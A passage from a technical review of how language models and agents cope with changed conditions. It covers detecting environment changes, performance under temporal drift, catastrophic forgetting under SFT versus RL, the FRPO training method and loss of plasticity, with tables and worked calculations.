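A suitable prompt can recover variety after some kinds of post-training but not others. The training here was deliberately one-sided, so these figures don't indicate how steerable commercial models are. The questions also have no correct answers, so steerability on them doesn't measure out-of-distribution accuracy. A prompt helps only if someone knows that conditions have changed and which behaviour the new conditions require.

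### Noticing that conditions have changed

Agents often have to discover for themselves that conditions have changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. For each task, they found an assumption behind a successful solution and altered the environment to make that assumption false, for example by making a directory read-only. They kept only altered tasks that a model could still solve.

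On the largest of three test sets, average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones. Telling the models exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered 71.7% of the loss on average. So in most of the recovered cases, the models could use a working strategy but had not found it without that help.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected a change in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Its success rate on altered tasks was also about twice as high, at 74.5% compared with 35.5%. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

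Changes that produce no error message may be harder to notice. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information agents received while using tools. In 30 cases where DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on the original task but failed on the altered one, it rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on unchecked.

Ordinary reward training did little to improve adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 8,000 tasks, then repeated the training with half of the tasks replaced by altered versions. In another run, the model also labelled each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

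| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half altered tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| Half altered tasks, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Training on ordinary tasks raised success on both the original and altered tasks, but widened the gap between them by nearly 17 points. Success on altered tasks stayed at about a fifth of success on the originals, so the model became more capable without becoming better at adapting. Training on altered tasks more than doubled success on new altered tasks, with no loss on the originals. This training gave the model practice both in using other strategies and in recognising when it needed them, and we can't tell from these scores which mattered more.

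## Performance now and robustness over time

Singh and colleagues improved a model's performance under both ordinary and changed conditions by training it on altered tasks, but developers may sometimes have to choose between a model that does better on today's cases and one that does better when the cases change.

### A break-even calculation

The following figures are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose a compact model gets 90% of familiar cases and 60% of shifted cases right, while a larger model gets 88% and 75%. If a share $q$ of all cases is shifted, their average accuracies are

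$$A_{\text{compact}} = 0.90 - 0.30q, \qquad A_{\text{larger}} = 0.88 - 0.13q.$$

The two are equal when $0.17q = 0.02$, so they break even when about 12% of cases are shifted.

| Share of shifted cases | Compact model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 6% | 88.2% | 87.2% |
| 12% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 30% | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 81.5% |

A test on familiar data, which corresponds to the first row, would favour the compact model. The break-even point depends heavily on the scores on shifted cases, which are usually the least certain. If the compact model actually scored 70% on those cases, the models would break even at 29%.

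Running cost favours the compact model. If the larger model costs an extra $k$ per case and each error costs $L$, the break-even share becomes

$$q = \frac{0.02 + k/L}{0.17}.$$

If the larger model costs one cent more per case to run and an error costs \$10, the two models break even when about 12% of cases are shifted. The break-even share rises to 18% if an error costs \$1 and to 71% if it costs 10 cents. If an error costs less than about 7 cents, the compact model is cheaper even when every case is shifted.

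Errors on shifted cases may also cost more than errors on familiar ones, for instance because they are unexpected and take longer to find. If they cost five times as much and running costs are equal, the break-even share falls from 12% to 2.6%.

The chance to retrain favours the compact model again. Suppose the share of shifted cases starts at zero and rises by two percentage points a month, and that retraining on recent data makes all of these cases familiar. Without retraining, the compact model falls behind after about six months. But if the developer retrains every six months, the share averages 6%, and the compact model is ahead by one point on average. The models break even if the developer retrains about every 12 months, and the larger model is ahead by about two points on average if the developer retrains every 24 months.

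### Performance on data from later dates

In practice, the share of unfamiliar cases doesn't rise so evenly. *Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of dated real-world data, tests models on data from after their training period. Accuracy was substantially lower on this later data than on data from the training period. On satellite images and two sets of hospital records, accuracy fell as the test dates moved further from the training period. On school portraits it fluctuated, and models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

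Language models show a more regular pattern. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models trained on text from different years. Their excess loss was smallest on text from years close to their training data and grew steadily as the gap in years widened. It grew faster for text written after the training data than for text written before it, and the later text is what matters for a model in use.

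Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, point out that accuracy can fall over time because a model fails to adapt or because the newer data are harder. Testing a compressed model and its original on data from the same dates would largely control for differences in difficulty.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) comes closest to such a test. They trained many kinds of network on all the data up to a certain date, then tested them on later periods. One task was to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text. The models included BERT and its distilled version, DistilBERT. The researchers left both unchanged and trained only a small output layer on top.

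BERT's mean squared error in predicting review ratings, with each rating counted equally, rose from 0.924 on reviews from the training period to 0.999 on later ones. DistilBERT's rose from 0.965 to 1.047. DistilBERT's error was higher in both periods, but it grew by only 0.007 more than BERT's. When the models were trained only on reviews from early 2014, BERT's error grew more, by 0.165 compared with 0.137 for DistilBERT. These figures are averages over three runs without significance tests, so they show no clear difference in how fast the two models declined.

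The same study found that models with the best scores on familiar data often declined fastest. On school portraits from 1905 to 2013, where the task was to predict the sex recorded for each student, the largest convolutional network lost 13.7 percentage points of accuracy on later years. The smallest fully connected network, which has no built-in way to recognise local patterns, lost 7.1. But the convolutional network still classified 79.0% of the later portraits correctly, compared with 62.3% for the fully connected network, so it would have been the better choice. Its lead disappeared only on the most distant years, when the accuracy of all the models was close to chance.

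Small networks did not show a clear advantage either. A convolutional network with 94,000 parameters lost 12.3 points, slightly less than the one with 2.1 million, but its accuracy on later years was about four points lower than the larger network's. The small networks were not compressed versions of larger ones.

No known study compares pruned or quantised models with their originals on data from later dates. The experiments on reward-trained models described earlier also used one-off shifts, such as from Reddit posts to news articles. Any claim that compression or reward optimisation makes models degrade faster over time is therefore an inference from tests on one-off shifts. For example, pruning's damage to rare facts would matter more if those facts became more common in later text, but nobody has measured this over time.

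### Forgetting during adaptation

The retraining example assumed that the compact model keeps its old abilities. Suppose instead that retraining raises its accuracy on new cases from 60% to 85% but lowers its accuracy on old ones from 90% to 85%. Average accuracy then improves only if more than one in six cases is new. Researchers call a large loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. After a developer has adapted a model repeatedly, a return to the old conditions can itself be a distribution shift.

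In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and online RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The RL reward was binary, success or failure, and training used no KL penalty.

A model that learns less may also forget less, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of accuracy on the new task. With RL, scores on older benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming, hardly changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task, but its scores on the older benchmarks fell much more, most sharply after training on mathematics. On the chemistry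 questions, SFT produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting model, $\pi_0$, and the trained model, $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

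A developer can calculate this without any data from the old tasks. To study the relationship closely, the researchers took a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further on the digits alone. In this further training, an answer counted as correct if it was odd when the pictured digit was odd, or even when it was even, so the network could answer "0" or "8" for a picture of a 4.

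Many different models can therefore be perfectly accurate on this task. Suppose the starting model gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20% when the image is a 4. It is already correct, so RL puts no pressure on it to change. But if SFT uses "0" as the label for every even digit, it might move the model to 96% for "0" and 1% for each of the others. The answers are no more accurate, but the KL divergence is about 2.1.

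In this experiment, a curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in its weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The researchers then calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's results. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model learns to give, and SFT with suitable examples can have it too.

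Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful model closest to the starting one. Actual training can move further from the starting model. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, a model rewarded equally for outputting 1 or 2 nearly always stopped outputting one of them. Stable benchmark scores also don't rule out a loss of diversity, such as the late fall in pass@256 during RLVR.

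### Is KL divergence the cause?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached similar results with more models and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured the average loss in scores on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the example answers. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means those scores rose.

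| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

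SFT gained more than GRPO on instructions, so some of its extra forgetting there may have come from learning more. That can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained far more than SFT and forgot almost nothing.

Both groups trace the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates in its current state. When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, forgetting stayed about the same in every case except when they trained Llama on instructions. REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison between attempts, also forgot little on most tasks, although it learned less. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch removed most of it. This could be an option for developers who can't afford full RL.

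The groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured it in their two smallest models and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting across all methods and tasks. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the correlation, because the KL values for Countdown were roughly 17 to 300 times those for MMLU. But the relationship also failed within tasks. They compared SFT on the larger model's answers with SFT on the starting model's own answers, in two models on three tasks, and the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less in four of the six comparisons. KL divergence separates RL from SFT well but seems less reliable for choosing between SFT datasets.

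RL can also cause forgetting. When Jin and colleagues used RL to train a model on mathematics, its safety score collapsed. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the starting model already did. Developers therefore need to test a model's old abilities after RL as well as after SFT.

### Forgetting from a teacher's style

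*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin et al., 2026) offers a more specific explanation of why correct examples can cause forgetting. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2, but a teacher may produce one of them far more often than the others. SFT trains the student to do the same, while a reward for correctness scores all three equally.

They studied this in a simple mathematical model that chooses between several wordings of two possible answers. It scores each wording by adding a part for meaning and a part for style, then gives the wording with the highest score. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 on a question from an old task. Training on a new task then teaches the model a style, which adds 0.8 to the teacher's favourite wording of the wrong answer and at most 0.1 to any wording of the right one. The wrong answer now leads by at least 0.2,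 so learning the style alone has made the model choose the wrong meaning.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen even when neither the starting model nor the teacher makes any errors. In the same setting, RL keeps the error at zero. Their explanation is compatible with the digit experiment, where always using "0" for even digits is a kind of style. But they identify a preference for certain wordings as a cause, while Shenfeld and colleagues measure the total distance from the starting model.

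The proof holds only under narrow conditions. The gap between SFT and RL disappears if the teacher uses all wordings equally or if the new task's inputs average to zero. SFT's errors also fade if training continues long enough with small steps. When the researchers simulated training on limited samples, RL made some errors too, though fewer than SFT. They did not train a language model. A direct test would run SFT on the same correct answers, written in one style for one model and in many styles for another, then compare how much each model forgets.

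### Preparing a model for later training

These studies change how a model learns the new task. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the training before it, so that the first ability survives whatever a later developer does. Their method, FRPO, assumes that later training will produce some model $Q$ within a KL distance $\rho$ of the current model $\pi$. It maximises the reward $r$ of the worst such model:

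$$\max_\pi\; \min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[r].$$

Checking every possible $Q$ would be impractical, but the problem reduces to maximising

$$-\lambda\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

for each prompt, where a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to low rewards. (The usual KL penalty for leaving the reference model remains.) Suppose one model always earns 0.80 on a prompt, while another earns 1 in 85% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85, and ordinary GRPO would prefer it. With $\lambda = 1$, its score falls to 0.77 while the first model's stays at 0.80, so FRPO prefers the consistent model. Consistency helps here because later training could easily make the second model's failures more common.

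Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with each method and then ran SFT on programming examples.

| First training | MATH-500 before SFT | MATH-500 after SFT | Programming after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |

FRPO lost 8.5 points in mathematics, compared with 30.7 for GRPO, and gained about as much as GRPO in programming. The best of the seven values of $\lambda$ tested was 2, but every value from 0.1 to 4 left MATH-500 accuracy above 53%. FRPO also preserved more of a model's refusals of harmful requests after later training on school mathematics.

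GRPO's large loss is consistent with the finding that RL causes less forgetting. That finding is about RL as the later training, which did little damage to existing abilities. In this case RL taught the first ability and SFT then damaged it, so an ability learned through RL isn't necessarily durable.

FRPO also protects only against later models within the chosen KL distance, and it relies on KL divergence as a measure of which changes are likely. If Chen and colleagues are right that changes of equal KL distance can cause unequal damage, some models within that distance may be much easier to reach than others, and FRPO may needlessly protect against changes that ordinary training would never make.

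### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated training can also make a network worse at learning new tasks. This is called loss of plasticity, and it differs from forgetting, which affects old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy fell from as high as 88% on early tasks to about the level of a linear model, or worse, by the 2,000th.

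Reward optimisation had the same problem. A simulated ant learned to walk with PPO while the researchers changed the floor's friction every two million time steps. It performed well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance collapsed after improving for about three million steps.

Many units in the networks had become almost inactive, and the remaining activity was less varied. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss of plasticity by resetting a small share of little-used units to random values throughout training. Compression by pruning would naturally remove units that contribute little. This might barely affect current accuracy but leave fewer units to reset for later learning, though no experiment here tested that.

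In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same decline in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

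Training on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it made all of them slower. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in an 83-million-parameter model. The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of five-billion-token blocks of training. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8.

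The formula predicts that the decline starts at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model and 9 trillion for a seven-billion-parameter one. Both figures are extrapolated well beyond the largest model tested, but they agree with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues. The study found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of pretraining, with no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models.

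Three small models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. Inactive units explained the decline less well than they seemed to in the earlier networks. They became more common in two of the three models that the researchers examined most closely, but not in the 12-million-parameter model, where plasticity fell the most. The changes in learning speed were also small, and much less severe than the collapse of the simulated ant. Even in the largest model, the early benefit was less than 2%.

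Retraining might therefore become less effective sooner for a compact model than for a larger one. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their small models from scratch, whereas a pruned model inherits weights from a larger network that has already been trained for a long time. To find out whether a pruned model learns new material as well as the larger network it came from, researchers would need to retrain both on the same sequence of new data and measure old and new abilities after each round.
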